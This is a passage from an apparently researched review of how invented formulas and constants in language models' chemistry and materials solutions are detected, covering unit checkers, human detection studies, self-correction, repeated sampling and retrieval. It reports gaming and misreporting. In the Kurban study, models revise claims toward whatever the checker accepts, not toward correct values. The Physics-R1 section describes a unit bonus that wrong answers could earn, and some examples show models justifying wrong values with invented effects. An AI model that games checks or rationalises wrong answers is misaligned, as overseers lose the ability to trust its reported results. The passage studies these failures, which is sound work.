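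Measurement error sets a lower limit on what counts as a mismatch. FreeSolv, a database of the energies released when molecules dissolve in water, assigns a default uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol to 459 of its 642 entries. At 25 °C, an error that large changes an equilibrium constant by a factor of about 2.8. A difference of 0.5 kcal/mol between a model's value and the table therefore doesn't show that the model invented its value.

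*Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 leading models reproduce published values digit by digit, using FreeSolv and 11 other datasets. All of them did so for textbook boiling points. Beyond those, recall was mostly confined to four widely copied datasets, which cover solubility, toxicity and the FreeSolv energies. One model's median error on FreeSolv was 0.020 kcal/mol, far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, which suggests that it recalled the published values. These results suggest that a reader with limited time should look up obscure properties first, because models are less likely to have memorised them.

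Sometimes a model gives a value for a property that the substance doesn't have. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (2025) asked three small models, with one to three billion parameters, for the melting points of the elements. The larger models got more right, but all three gave a melting point for helium, which does not freeze at normal pressure at any temperature.

A tabulated property can also test a formula. DeepSeek-V3's wrong relation for silicon gives a cell edge of 0.270 nm. Eight silicon atoms in a cube of that size would have a density of 18.9 g/cm³, which is close to that of gold. Handbooks give 2.33 g/cm³ for silicon. This check takes one line of calculation and doesn't require knowing how silicon atoms touch.

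Such comparisons also flag some genuine data. The perovskite database compares reported solar-cell efficiencies with values calculated from the current, voltage, fill factor (a measure of how much of the available power the cell delivers) and incoming light. The two matched to within 0.2 percentage points in only 82.2 per cent of the 40,640 entries that people had compiled from the literature. The mismatches reflect different reporting practices and the way people combined the data, so inconsistent numbers alone don't show that anyone made them up.

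### Recalculating

The reader should first recalculate the solution exactly as written, with its own formula and values. If the result differs from the stated answer, the solution contains an arithmetic slip or uses a value that it doesn't show. In the second case, the reader can often work backwards. A solution that gives 0.0714 M for the second-order reaction without stating $k$ must have used

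$$k = \frac{1/0.0714 - 1/0.100}{100} = 0.040\ \text{M}^{-1}\text{s}^{-1}.$$

Substituting the answer into the definition of a quantity given in the question can also expose an error. The invented resilience formula gives a yield strength of about 4,460 MPa. A steel that strong would have a resilience of $4{,}460^2/(2 \times 207{,}000) = 48$ MPa, but the value given in the question is 2.07 MPa.

The table shows which check detects each error in the second-order example. All the wrong versions give the right limits at the start and after a long time.

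| What the solver does | Answer (M) | Units consistent? | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first-order formula | 0.00067 | No | The unit of $kt$ |
| Takes $k$ to be 0.040 M⁻¹s⁻¹ | 0.0714 | Yes | Tracing $k$ to the question |
| Writes $2kt$ for $kt$ | 0.0500 | Yes | The question's definition of $k$ |
| Assumes an order of 3/2 | 0.0312 | Yes | The units of $k$ in the question |
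| Puts $[\text{A}]_0$ in the exponent | 0.0607 | Yes | Restarting after 50 seconds |
| Calculates $kt$ as 0.5 | 0.0952 | Yes | Recalculation |

### Automatic checkers

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most complete unit checkers for model solutions. A small language model first extracts the given quantities and their units from the question. It extracted all of them in 95.2 per cent of validation cases. The solver must then write each step as an operation from a fixed list, with its inputs and output. A program repeats the operation, compares its result with the solver's, and checks that the units match using Pint, a software library for units. The program discards any step that fails, and a trained model ranks the rest.

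The list covers 94.2 per cent of the steps in the test problems. Its chemistry operations include the ideal gas law, pH and the Nernst equation, but no rate law for a chemical reaction. The closest operation is radioactive decay, which is first-order. For the second-order example, a solver would have to build the formula from general algebra, and the program would check the algebra but not the choice of rate law.

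Zi and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that passes a program's check. The question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 joules. The solver instead calculates the object's momentum, 6 kg·m/s, and the program accepts the step because the number and unit are correct for momentum. Checking that the answer is in joules would catch this error, but it would not catch a solver that used the initial speed where the formula needs the final one.

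Among 100 mathematics problems that needed more than four steps, flawed reasoning ran without raising an error in 5 per cent of cases with the checking program, compared with 21 per cent with ordinary Python code. On science questions, the program improved results by an average of 3.6 per cent, which Zi and colleagues take as evidence that most failures in physical reasoning come from errors of structure and units. But the program also checks arithmetic, so the gain doesn't show how much the unit check contributed.

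A checker can also give credit for units that only look correct. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained a model with rewards for several features of its solutions besides the final answer, including a bonus when a program recognised every unit name. The program never tested whether the equations balanced, so a wrong force of 42.0 newtons could earn the same bonus as the correct 19.6. On three of four tests, training with all the bonuses gave worse results than rewarding only correct answers, and on the fourth the results were about the same. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unit bonus, but it gives no reason to trust a high "unit score" without knowing what the program measures.

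Other designs fail when the units they are given are wrong or missing. In *VerityMath* (2023), programs contain assertions that test the units of each quantity, but both the assigned units and the assertions may be wrong. The grader in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) has a tool for converting units, but it is instructed to accept a correct number without a unit.

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes a checker that tests more than units. It matches the objects in a problem to a library of 147 templates for physical laws, then tests whether the working obeys those laws and whether the intermediate values agree with the final answer. A similar library for chemistry could catch an invented rate law if it contained the right law for that reaction. But rate laws differ between reactions, so the library would need measured data as well as general principles.

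Kurban and colleagues provide the best error rates for checks on materials data. Their programs test models' claims about X-ray diffraction, microscope images, Raman spectra and three calculated properties. When the researchers planted false claims in real data, the programs found every one. People then reviewed flagged claims by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at least 100 for each type of check, and confirmed between 77 and 95 per cent as real errors. Diffraction had the most false alarms. Of its 23 disputed flags, 16 concerned a position within 1 degree of a real peak but outside the half-degree tolerance.

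The programs caught every planted error, but these were the types of error they were built to find, so the perfect score is weak evidence that they would catch others. The microscopy check, for instance, rejects a claimed feature only if it is larger than the whole image, so a model could get a particle's size wrong by a factor of ten and still pass.

Passing a check is also weaker evidence that a claim is correct once the model has seen the checker's objections. When four models revised their flagged claims about diffraction and Raman peaks, the share of claims that passed rose for all four, from 37 to 64 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By a stricter measure, only 29.8 per cent of the four models' final diffraction claims and 9.9 per cent of their Raman claims were right. Kurban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly moved to values the checker would accept instead of finding the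 correct ones. That seems likely, though comparing the same claims' accuracy before and after the feedback would be a stronger test.

### How well people find inventions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four answers by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electromagnetism. One answer in each subject was wrong. The students accepted the wrong answers in 6 of 76 judgements, or 7.9 per cent, and rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76, or 21.1 per cent. (One sentence in the paper says that they were worse at rejecting wrong answers, but the counts show the opposite.)

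Students who used AI more often tended to make more mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between frequency of use and accuracy. The result is tentative because the accuracy score was based on only four judgements per student. It also doesn't show that using AI made the students less careful.

The low acceptance rate probably wouldn't carry over to chemistry calculations. The questions were multiple-choice tests of basic concepts, and each answer came with only a brief explanation. A student could solve each question independently and compare answer letters. An invented activation energy in a long calculation is harder to notice, because most students don't know what value to expect.

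Most rejections could be false alarms. Suppose 8 per cent of a set of chemistry solutions contain an invention and readers make errors at the students' rates. Among 1,000 solutions, the readers would correctly reject about 74 and wrongly reject about 194. Only about 28 per cent of the rejected solutions would contain an invention, so someone would have to check each one against a source before counting it as a detection.

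A list of possible errors can help experts notice what they would otherwise overlook. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to judge answers to questions about their own papers. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, generated the answers after being given passages from the papers. The experts first commented freely, then went through a list of 34 questions about specific kinds of error.

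According to the paper's table, only one expert noticed fabricated citation details without the list, while eight reported them with it, though the paper's text names five. The experts always used the list second, so rereading the answers could explain some of the improvement. The size of the change still suggests that the list helped, especially since only one expert had set out to check the citations beforehand.

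The results for numbers and formulas are less encouraging. One expert noticed invented numerical data in the free reading, and none reported more with the list. Two noticed invented equations or mathematical relations, but the list had no question about these, so the study didn't test whether one would have helped. Nobody counted all the inventions in the answers, so it is also unclear how many the experts missed.

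These experts had written the papers that the answers were about, an advantage that a chemistry grader rarely has. Citations are also easier to check than rate laws, because a search quickly shows whether a paper exists. A list for chemistry would need more specific questions, such as which measurement or mechanism supports each exponent and which table gives each constant at the stated temperature. It should also be short, because the experts found the 34 questions tiring.

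## Asking the model to check its own work

Asking a model to look for mistakes in its own solution is the easiest check, because it needs no reference solution, handbook or second program. On materials-science calculations, however, it has so far made more correct answers wrong than it has corrected wrong ones.

### Answer, review, revise

Zhang and colleagues tested self-correction in three turns. The model first answered the question. They then prompted it with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." Finally, they asked it to improve the answer based on the problems it found and to restate its final answer. They gave the model no new information and did not tell it whether its first answer was right.

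The review prompt presupposes that there are problems to find, although it sounds neutral. A model that has solved the question correctly can comply only by criticising a correct solution. The third message also presupposes that the review found problems.

In the 2026 version of MatSciBench, five models went through this procedure without extended reasoning. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points over 5,125 answers, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The October 2025 version, which had Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of Kimi K2, gives each model's scores as percentages.

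| Model | First answer | After self-correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.32 | 68.00 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.15 | 64.39 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.90 | 62.34 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.73 | 68.00 | −2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.61 | 69.95 | −1.7 |

The weakest model gained the most, partly because it had fewer correct answers to lose. If a model gets a share $a$ of its first answers right, fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, its score changes by

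$$(1-a)f - ab.$$

Suppose 70 per cent of the first answers in the 2026 test were right, which is close to most of the scores in the table. The models then fixed about 15 per cent of their wrong answers and broke about 10 per cent of their right ones. These rates would lower the score, because at 70 per cent accuracy a model has to fix wrong answers 2.3 times as often as it breaks right ones to keep its score.

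Zhang and colleagues attribute 69.6 per cent of the losses to false problem identification, where the model objected to something that was correct. Another 5.4 per cent came from hallucinated constraints, conditions the question does not impose. Of the improvements, 28.6 per cent came from catching a formula error.

These percentages probably come from a sample, because no whole number out of 342 gives 5.4 per cent and none out of 233 gives 28.6 per cent. The smallest sample that fits both figures for the losses is 56 answers, which would mean that only three had a hallucinated constraint.

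If the shares hold for all the changed answers, the reviews caught about 67 formula errors and added hallucinated constraints to about 18 answers. These counts don't show that the reviews reduced the number of inventions, because some of the 67 were probably real formulas that the model had misapplied or got slightly wrong, and some of the false objections may have led a model to replace a correct formula with an invented one. In the 2025 results, self-correction did not consistently reduce any category of error, including hallucinated content.

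### The argument that models cannot correct themselves

The procedure follows *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, in which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on outside help. The earlier experimenters had compared each answer with the key and stopped the revisions once it was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1 per cent after one review and 74.7 after two. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 and then 89.0, though it was tested on only 200 questions.

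Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also tried three review prompts on Llama 2. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0 per cent to 43.5 when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, to 46.5 when asked to decide whether the answer was correct and find the problems if not, and to 58.0 when asked to verify the answer and explain. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, however, the last prompt lowered accuracy most, from 64.0 to 24.0 per cent. Wording clearly matters, but all three prompts lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used a single review prompt, so it is unclear how much of the loss they measured would have been avoided with a more neutral one.

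A review can also look useful because the first prompt was poor. A published experiment on writing under constraints reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 per cent after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the result was 81.8 per cent before self-correction and 75.1 per cent after it. Similarly, in chemistry, if the review prompt is the first to mention checking units, an improvement may show only that the original question should have included that instruction.

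### Why an invention survives review

When a model reviews its own solution containing the invented resilience formula $\sigma_y = (U_rE^2)^{1/3}$, it can repeat the arithmetic and check the units without finding an error. To reject the formula, it has to recall the correct law or derive it from the triangle under the stress-strain line. It may manage this on a second attempt, but a model that could do so easily would probably have done it the first time. An invented Young's modulus is even harder to catch, because the model can't derive the true value from the question.

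A model can detect an error in its answer and still lack the correct formula. In the nickel oxide problem, DeepSeek-V3 flagged its result as the wrong magnitude, then offered the same invented formula as the correction more than twenty times.

Sometimes a model gets a fact wrong in a solution but right when asked about it separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, examined wrong solutions by two small Qwen3 models to problems from a mathematics training set. A larger model located the false statement in each solution and rewrote it as a separate question, which the small model then answered. Nearly 70 per cent of the hallucinations were of this kind. The earlier lines of the solution apparently caused these errors, and they could easily cause them again if the model still sees those lines when it checks its work.

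Models also seem less likely to reject false statements that appear as their own. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted false claims, such as $5 \times 16 = 96$, in a model's reasoning and asked it to check the work. They then repeated the test with the same claim also shown as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected none of the 30 false arithmetic claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected 86.7 per cent when they also appeared as memory. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 53.3 and 93.3 per cent, respectively.

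This suggests pasting a solution into a new conversation as somebody else's work. But the change of label did not make final answers more accurate, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, likewise found that open-weight models often repaired errors planted in their reasoning, sometimes without acknowledging them. Planted arithmetic errors are easier to correct than invented constants, since a model can recalculate $5 \times 16$ but not the density of an alloy.

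Asking a model to find errors in a correct solution can lead it to invent one. Suppose a model has correctly solved the earlier gas-expansion problem and got 1,013 joules. When told to find errors, it writes that it "neglected the reversible nature of the expansion", although the question did not specify a reversible expansion, and changes the answer to 1,729 joules. The new answer may look more sophisticated than the correct one.

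### Tests on newer models

The models in the MatSciBench experiment are old, and reasoning models already check some of their work before they answer. The closest newer test for chemistry is *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), which asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for facts such as molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups, which describe a crystal's symmetry. Self-criticism changed the error rate by at most one percentage point for molecular formulas and space groups. For formation energies, it raised the error rate from 31 to 38 per cent because it made 55 correct answers wrong and fixed only 35 wrong ones.

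That rise may be partly due to a grading error. Formation energies are usually negative, and the grading program misread one form of the minus sign. Polat and colleagues found this error in about a quarter of the answers from Chain-of-Verification, a more elaborate method, but did not correct the self-criticism figure for it. The safer conclusion is that self-criticism did not help.

In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions about its own factual claims, answers them independently and then revises the draft. This should help when the model can state a fact correctly on its own but gets it wrong while drafting. The error rate for molecular formulas fell only from 21.7 to 18.8 per cent, and the rate for formation energies, after the minus signs were corrected, fell only from 31.3 to 29.5 per cent. Most of these errors look like gaps in knowledge, unlike the mathematical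 errors that Hu and colleagues studied. The comparison is imperfect, because the chemistry questions asked for facts directly and required less working that could lead to an error. Polat and colleagues also limited answers to 1,200 tokens, which leaves a reasoning model little room to check its work.

Kurban and colleagues got a similar result with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, that read X-ray diffraction patterns and Raman spectra. When told to double-check without any feedback from a program, the models spoiled 34 acceptable claims and repaired 29 out of 542. When simply asked to reconsider, they spoiled 24 and repaired 15 out of 562. The difference between spoiled and repaired claims is not statistically significant in either case.

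The most favourable evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on logic puzzles, expert-level questions and word games. A second pass improved the pooled scores on every test. The largest gains were on puzzles where the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula came out true. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check, and the models changed at most 2.1 per cent of all answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 97 to 100 per cent.

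A model can check part of a chemistry calculation by substituting its answer back into the equation, but it cannot check a recalled density that way. The expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam test something closer to this kind of recall. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its answers to them, it changed 10.6 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point.

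DeepSeek V3.1 improved more on the same questions, from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent, but it changed 63 per cent of its correct answers, worth 8.5 percentage points, to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had so few correct answers to lose. Stav and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for this test, so a model can also fix an answer by luck when it switches options.

Results from other fields are mixed. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests how well models classify astronomical alerts. On a second look at only 35 alerts, Claude Opus 4.7 changed some answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. GPT-5.4 made both kinds of change, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made neither. *AhaPro* (2026) used picture puzzles to study how models check their work before giving a final answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong initial answers, not counting one near-match, but made no net gain.

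More capable models are not reliably better at correcting their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94 per cent accuracy corrected 16.7 per cent of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to correct. The Claude model in the same study detected only 10.1 per cent of its errors but corrected 29.1 per cent, so it probably made many of its corrections by solving the problem again rather than by finding the mistake. Training can help, at least for small models. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models learned to judge their own solutions much more accurately.

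None of these experiments had the newest reasoning models review long chemistry calculations, so the MatSciBench loss may not apply to current models. There is still little reason to trust a model to find an invented constant by reviewing its own work unaided.

### Keeping only confident revisions

StructChem, the method in *Structured Chemistry Reasoning with Large Language Models*, has GPT-4 write down the formulas it needs and then the reasoning that uses them. GPT-4 reviews each part separately and gives its revisions a confidence score, and StructChem discards those with low scores. Reviewing the formulas separately makes an error in them less likely to go unnoticed among the arithmetic, and discarding low-confidence revisions keeps them from replacing correct lines.

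The method raised GPT-4's scores on chemistry problems, but part of the gain came from the instruction to write the formulas first. GPT-4's remaining errors still included incorrect formulas. The same model writes each formula and rates it, so it will keep an invented rate law that it rates highly.

More recently, Polat and colleagues asked their four models how likely each answer was to be correct. The estimates averaged 87 per cent, close to the actual accuracy of 83 per cent. They were less reliable for individual answers. When answers were grouped by confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 14 percentage points.

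Kurban and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words as a measure of confidence, and found that the model was usually more confident in claims that broke a physical constraint than in claims that did not. The measure ranked the faulty claim as less certain only 31.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. These were mostly claims about measurements and material properties, so the results for formulas could differ, but a high confidence score cannot replace a source for a constant.

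### Agreement between repeated solutions

Another self-check is to have the model solve the question several times, without seeing its earlier attempts, and compare the results. The temperature has to be above 0, because at 0, the MatSciBench setting, the attempts would be nearly identical and their agreement would be very weak evidence that they are correct.

For ordinary errors, taking the most common of several answers works better than criticism. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 76.7 per cent with one solution, 82.5 with three and 88.2 with nine. When three copies of the model debated their answers instead, accuracy was 83.0 per cent after nine responses.

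Repetition exposes an invented constant if the model invents a different one each time. In the resilience problem, if the model invents Young's moduli of 150, 190 and 230 GPa in three runs, it gets yield strengths of 788, 887 and 976 MPa. The spread shows that something in the solution has no firm basis. If the model uses 150 GPa in every run, it gets 788 MPa each time, and repetition doesn't reveal the invented constant.

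A majority vote can make a recurring error more common. Suppose a model uses the same false constant in 70 per cent of its runs and the correct one in the rest. A vote among nine independent runs is then wrong about 90 per cent of the time. If the false constant appears in only 30 per cent of runs, the vote is wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

Polat and colleagues measured how often disagreement among a model's answers reveals false chemical facts. They took eight answers from each model and flagged a claim if no value appeared more than twice. They also tried semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and then measures their spread. In the table, recall is the share of wrong claims that the method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged claims that were wrong.

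| Claim | Agreement: recall | Agreement: precision | Semantic entropy: recall | Semantic entropy: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Formation energy | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Space group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The models' answers about rare compounds varied, so the agreement check caught 86 per cent of the errors on them. Polat and colleagues had expected the models to repeat the same false formula with confidence.

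For space groups, however, the check missed 83 per cent of the errors, probably because a model that cannot reliably identify a crystal's symmetry gives the same common space group each time. The silicon error discussed earlier could recur in the same way, because DeepSeek-V3 used a familiar relation from another crystal structure. The check is also poorly suited to catching invented values that have an obvious default, such as a yield strain of 0.2 per cent.

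The check also flags many correct answers. Six in ten flagged molecular formulas were correct, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the check flagged 94 per cent of the correct formation energies. Numerical values vary slightly from run to run even when they are roughly right, so a reader should compare them within a tolerance. A flag does not supply the correct answer. When Polat and colleagues had models regenerate flagged formation energies without a reference value, only 46 per cent of the new answers were correct, and repairing the rest takes outside information.

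A comparison of runs to detect invented formulas and constants should cover the formulas and constants as well as the final answers. In the band-gap problem, for example, runs with different invented values of $\sigma_0$ would still agree on the answer. Final answers can also differ when nothing was invented, as when two runs estimate the copper content of an alloy by different valid approximations.

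### Comparing the steps

Hu and colleagues apply the idea of agreement to individual steps, but they use it to train a model and not to check a finished solution. During training the model writes several solutions to each problem. It then judges whether each of the other solutions supports a given step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The score for step $k$ is

$$r_k = \sum_j \alpha_j s_{jk},$$

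where $s_{jk}$ is the verdict from solution $j$ and the weight $\alpha_j$ is larger if that solution reached the right final answer. Training then favours the steps with higher scores.

The method was tested on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, not on chemistry. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.3 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition when trained with the method, and 26.7 per cent with the same kind of training without step scores, but the competition has only 30 problems. With the method, accuracy rose from 73.4 to 74.6 per cent on MATH-500 and fell from 92.6 to 92.0 per cent on GSM8K.

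The method relies on the model getting the relevant fact wrong in only some of its solutions. If all the solutions contain the same false density, they agree, and the false step gets a high score. Giving more weight to solutions with correct final answers helps only if the false density changes the answer enough for the grader to reject it.

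## Supplying formulas, search results and code

A model that reviews its own solution has only the knowledge it started with. Researchers can supply what it may be missing, such as a formula, a value from a database, search results or a program to do the arithmetic. These aids also help diagnose failures. If a model fails without a formula but succeeds with it, missing knowledge is a likely cause.

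The experiment is easy to misinterpret when a solution contains two errors. Suppose a solver invents both the resilience formula $\sigma_y = (U_rE^2)^{1/3}$ and a Young's modulus of 150 GPa for the steel. The correct yield strength is 926 MPa.

| What the solver receives | Answer (MPa) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,598 |
| The correct formula | 788 |
| The correct modulus | 4,460 |
| Both | 926 |
| A Python interpreter | 3,598 |

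Supplying only the formula leaves the answer outside a 5 per cent tolerance, so someone who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the solver already knew the formula. Supplying only the correct modulus makes the answer less accurate. Providing Python doesn't change the answer, because the solver's arithmetic was already right.

### The correct formulas

Liu and colleagues gave four models the formulas from the reference solutions to 458 of OmniMatBench's calculation questions. The models still had to match the symbols to the question, handle the units and calculate. In another condition, they mixed the correct set of formulas with sets for similar problems and didn't tell the model which was correct. The table gives average scores in per cent. Intern-S1-Pro is an open-weight model specialised in science.

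| Model | No formulas | Correct formulas | Correct formulas among wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.47 | 35.62 | 33.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.37 | 27.98 | 26.01 |
| o3 | 19.73 | 25.92 | 23.65 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 25.67 | 30.18 | 27.83 |

Giving the models the correct formulas recovered about 14 per cent of the marks Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost, and 6 to 8 per cent for the other three, so most of the failures had other causes.

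Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is applying materials knowledge to the conditions of a particular problem, not getting access to formulas. This probably explains some of the remaining errors. Given a general law for crack growth, for example, the solver must still find the alloy's constants and read the crack's size from a drawing, and can invent either. But the remaining errors also include sound answers that lost marks because the last digit differed or the reference answer was faulty. Nobody has measured how a perfect solver would score under this marking, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's remaining 64 per cent comes from poor application.

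The gains can also overstate how much knowledge the model lacked. In the foam problem, the reference's formula leaves out the air in the pores, which GPT-5.5 had validly included. A model given this formula would get the expected 0.036 g/cm³ and score higher without learning anything about foam.

A similar difficulty arises in scientific programming. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 with and without background notes, and examines 31 subproblems that at least two of the three solved only with the notes. One concerns a finite-element calculation, which solves a differential equation by dividing a region into small pieces. The question states an unusual form of the equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook form without noting the change. The question already contained the equation they needed, so the notes must have helped in some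 other way, perhaps by making the unusual form harder to overlook.

Another subproblem concerns a method for holding a simulated material at a constant temperature. The models had learned the method but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a time step twice, so the notes served as a check on the program. An error that disappears when the solver receives the formula therefore may not come from missing knowledge, and someone has to read the original solution to judge. If that solution contains a relation with no source, as in the nickel oxide problem, missing knowledge is the better explanation.

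*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) diagnoses errors without a second run. A model judge compares a correct answer from a stronger reasoner with a wrong one from a weaker reasoner, and classifies the weaker one as lacking knowledge, reasoning ability or both. But the judge has to infer the cause from the text. It could reasonably attribute DeepSeek-V3's nickel oxide formula to missing knowledge of Wagner's theory or to a failure to derive the formula. Supplying Wagner's equation and running the problem again would give better evidence.

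### Choosing among formulas

The wrong sets of formulas lowered each model's score by about two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about four-fifths of its gain and Intern-S1-Pro about half. Two points is about nine questions, so the drop for any one model could be due to chance, but all four models dropped by similar amounts. It seems models can usually pick out the right formulas when they are present.

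In ordinary use, they may not be present. Liu and colleagues also describe a search that ranks stored problems by the words they share with the question. If the question and a stored problem with its formulas have $n$ words in common, out of $N$ different words in the two together, the stored problem scores

$$\frac{n}{N} + \frac{n}{100}.$$

Suppose a solver needs the "linear density of atoms along the [111] direction in silicon", and the library contains the same phrase for iron. Counting only these words, the two phrases share 9 of 11 and score 0.91. A stored problem that asks "how many silicon atoms are there per nanometre on the body diagonal" uses the geometry the solver needs, but it shares only 3 of 19 words and scores 0.19. The search would rank the iron formula first, which is the same formula DeepSeek-V3 misapplied to silicon when working unaided.

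The prompt for this search tells the model to check that each formula fits the problem before using it. The scores in the table come from the controlled mixture, which always contained the correct set, so they probably overestimate how well the model would do with a real formula library.

### Search results

Zhang and colleagues tested web search in a case study in the October 2025 version of MatSciBench. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a search query for each question, and a search service returned up to five results. DeepSeek-V3 then summarised the results and solved the question with the summary in its prompt. With search, it misread fewer questions, but it made no fewer domain-knowledge errors and produced slightly more hallucinated content. The main text of the 2026 version omits the case study.

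An appendix gives error counts for Gemini 2.0 Flash under the same procedure.

| Error | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Problem comprehension | 136 | 132 |
| Calculation | 124 | 129 |
| Domain knowledge | 118 | 116 |
| Solution strategy | 27 | 32 |
| Hallucinated content | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 414 | 420 |

An increase of two hallucinated solutions is not evidence that search causes hallucination, particularly since Gemini 2.0 Flash also assigned the labels. The domain-knowledge row is more informative because search is supposed to supply missing facts, yet it removed only 2 of 118 such errors. Without search, hallucinated content made up about 2 per cent of this model's labelled errors, although that figure probably omits many invented constants and inputs, as discussed earlier.

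One of the printed examples shows how search can spoil a correct solution. A copolymer (a polymer built from two kinds of unit) is 35 per cent ethylene and 65 per cent propylene by weight, and the solver has to find the fraction of each kind of unit. Ethylene units weigh 28 g/mol and propylene units 42 g/mol, so the ethylene fraction is

$$\frac{35/28}{35/28 + 65/42} = 0.447.$$

DeepSeek-V3 correctly calculated 0.447 without search. With search, it calculated 0.447 again, but then cited the summary's values of 0.220 for ethylene and 0.780 for propylene. It wrote that these values "suggest a different calculation method or additional considerations", such as crosslinking, and gave them as its answer.

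Crosslinks join chains without changing the proportion of units in them. A quick check also rules out 0.220, because a copolymer with that fraction would be only 16 per cent ethylene by weight. DeepSeek-V3 supported the number with an invented crosslinking effect, much as o1 used an invented rule to keep its expression from vanishing.

Zhang and colleagues blame wrong retrieved information. The number could have come from a web page about a different copolymer, or DeepSeek-V3 could have introduced the error when it summarized the five search results. Finding out would require comparing the summary with those results. Anyone who audits solutions written with search should therefore keep the original results, because the summary alone doesn't establish where a value came from.

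In the other example, search helped. An inspection guarantees that a ceramic part has no flaws larger than 25 micrometres, and the solver has to find the highest safe stress from the fracture toughness $K_{IC}$. The formula is

$$\sigma = \frac{K_{IC}}{\sqrt{\pi a}},$$

where $a$ is the crack length for a crack at the surface and half the length for one inside the material. Without search, DeepSeek-V3 halved the 25 micrometres and got about 479 MPa for silicon carbide. With search, it used the full 25 micrometres and got the expected 338.5 MPa.

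The search led the model to the textbook's interpretation of "flaw size", which the question leaves ambiguous. It didn't correct an invented formula, since the model used the same formula both times. This fits the small drop in comprehension errors. The benefit is real, but it differs from supplying a missing law or constant.

### Databases of constants and properties

A database is a more controlled source than the web, and it should help most where models recall values poorly. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) tested six models on 293 thermodynamics problems without giving them tables. The models scored between 85 and 98 per cent on simple property questions, such as the enthalpy (heat content) of steam at a given temperature and pressure. Scores ranged from 45 to 89.5 per cent on questions about water above its critical point, where properties change steeply.

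One model estimated the enthalpy of water at 402 °C and 25.3 MPa as 1,887 kJ/kg by interpolating between memorized values. The accepted equations give 2,586 kJ/kg. Such an estimate is an invented constant if the solution presents it as a table value, and a lookup would replace it with an actual one.

Recall was also poor for the refrigerant R-134a. On problems about single components such as compressors, the models scored 44 to 63 per cent with R-134a and 75 to 98 per cent with water. Düzkar attributes the gap to how rarely refrigerant tables appear in training data. But most of the R-134a questions concerned compressors, and models often multiplied by a compressor's efficiency where they should have divided, which a property table wouldn't correct. A table also wouldn't have stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from repeatedly using formulas for constant specific heat in problems that specified variable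 specific heat.

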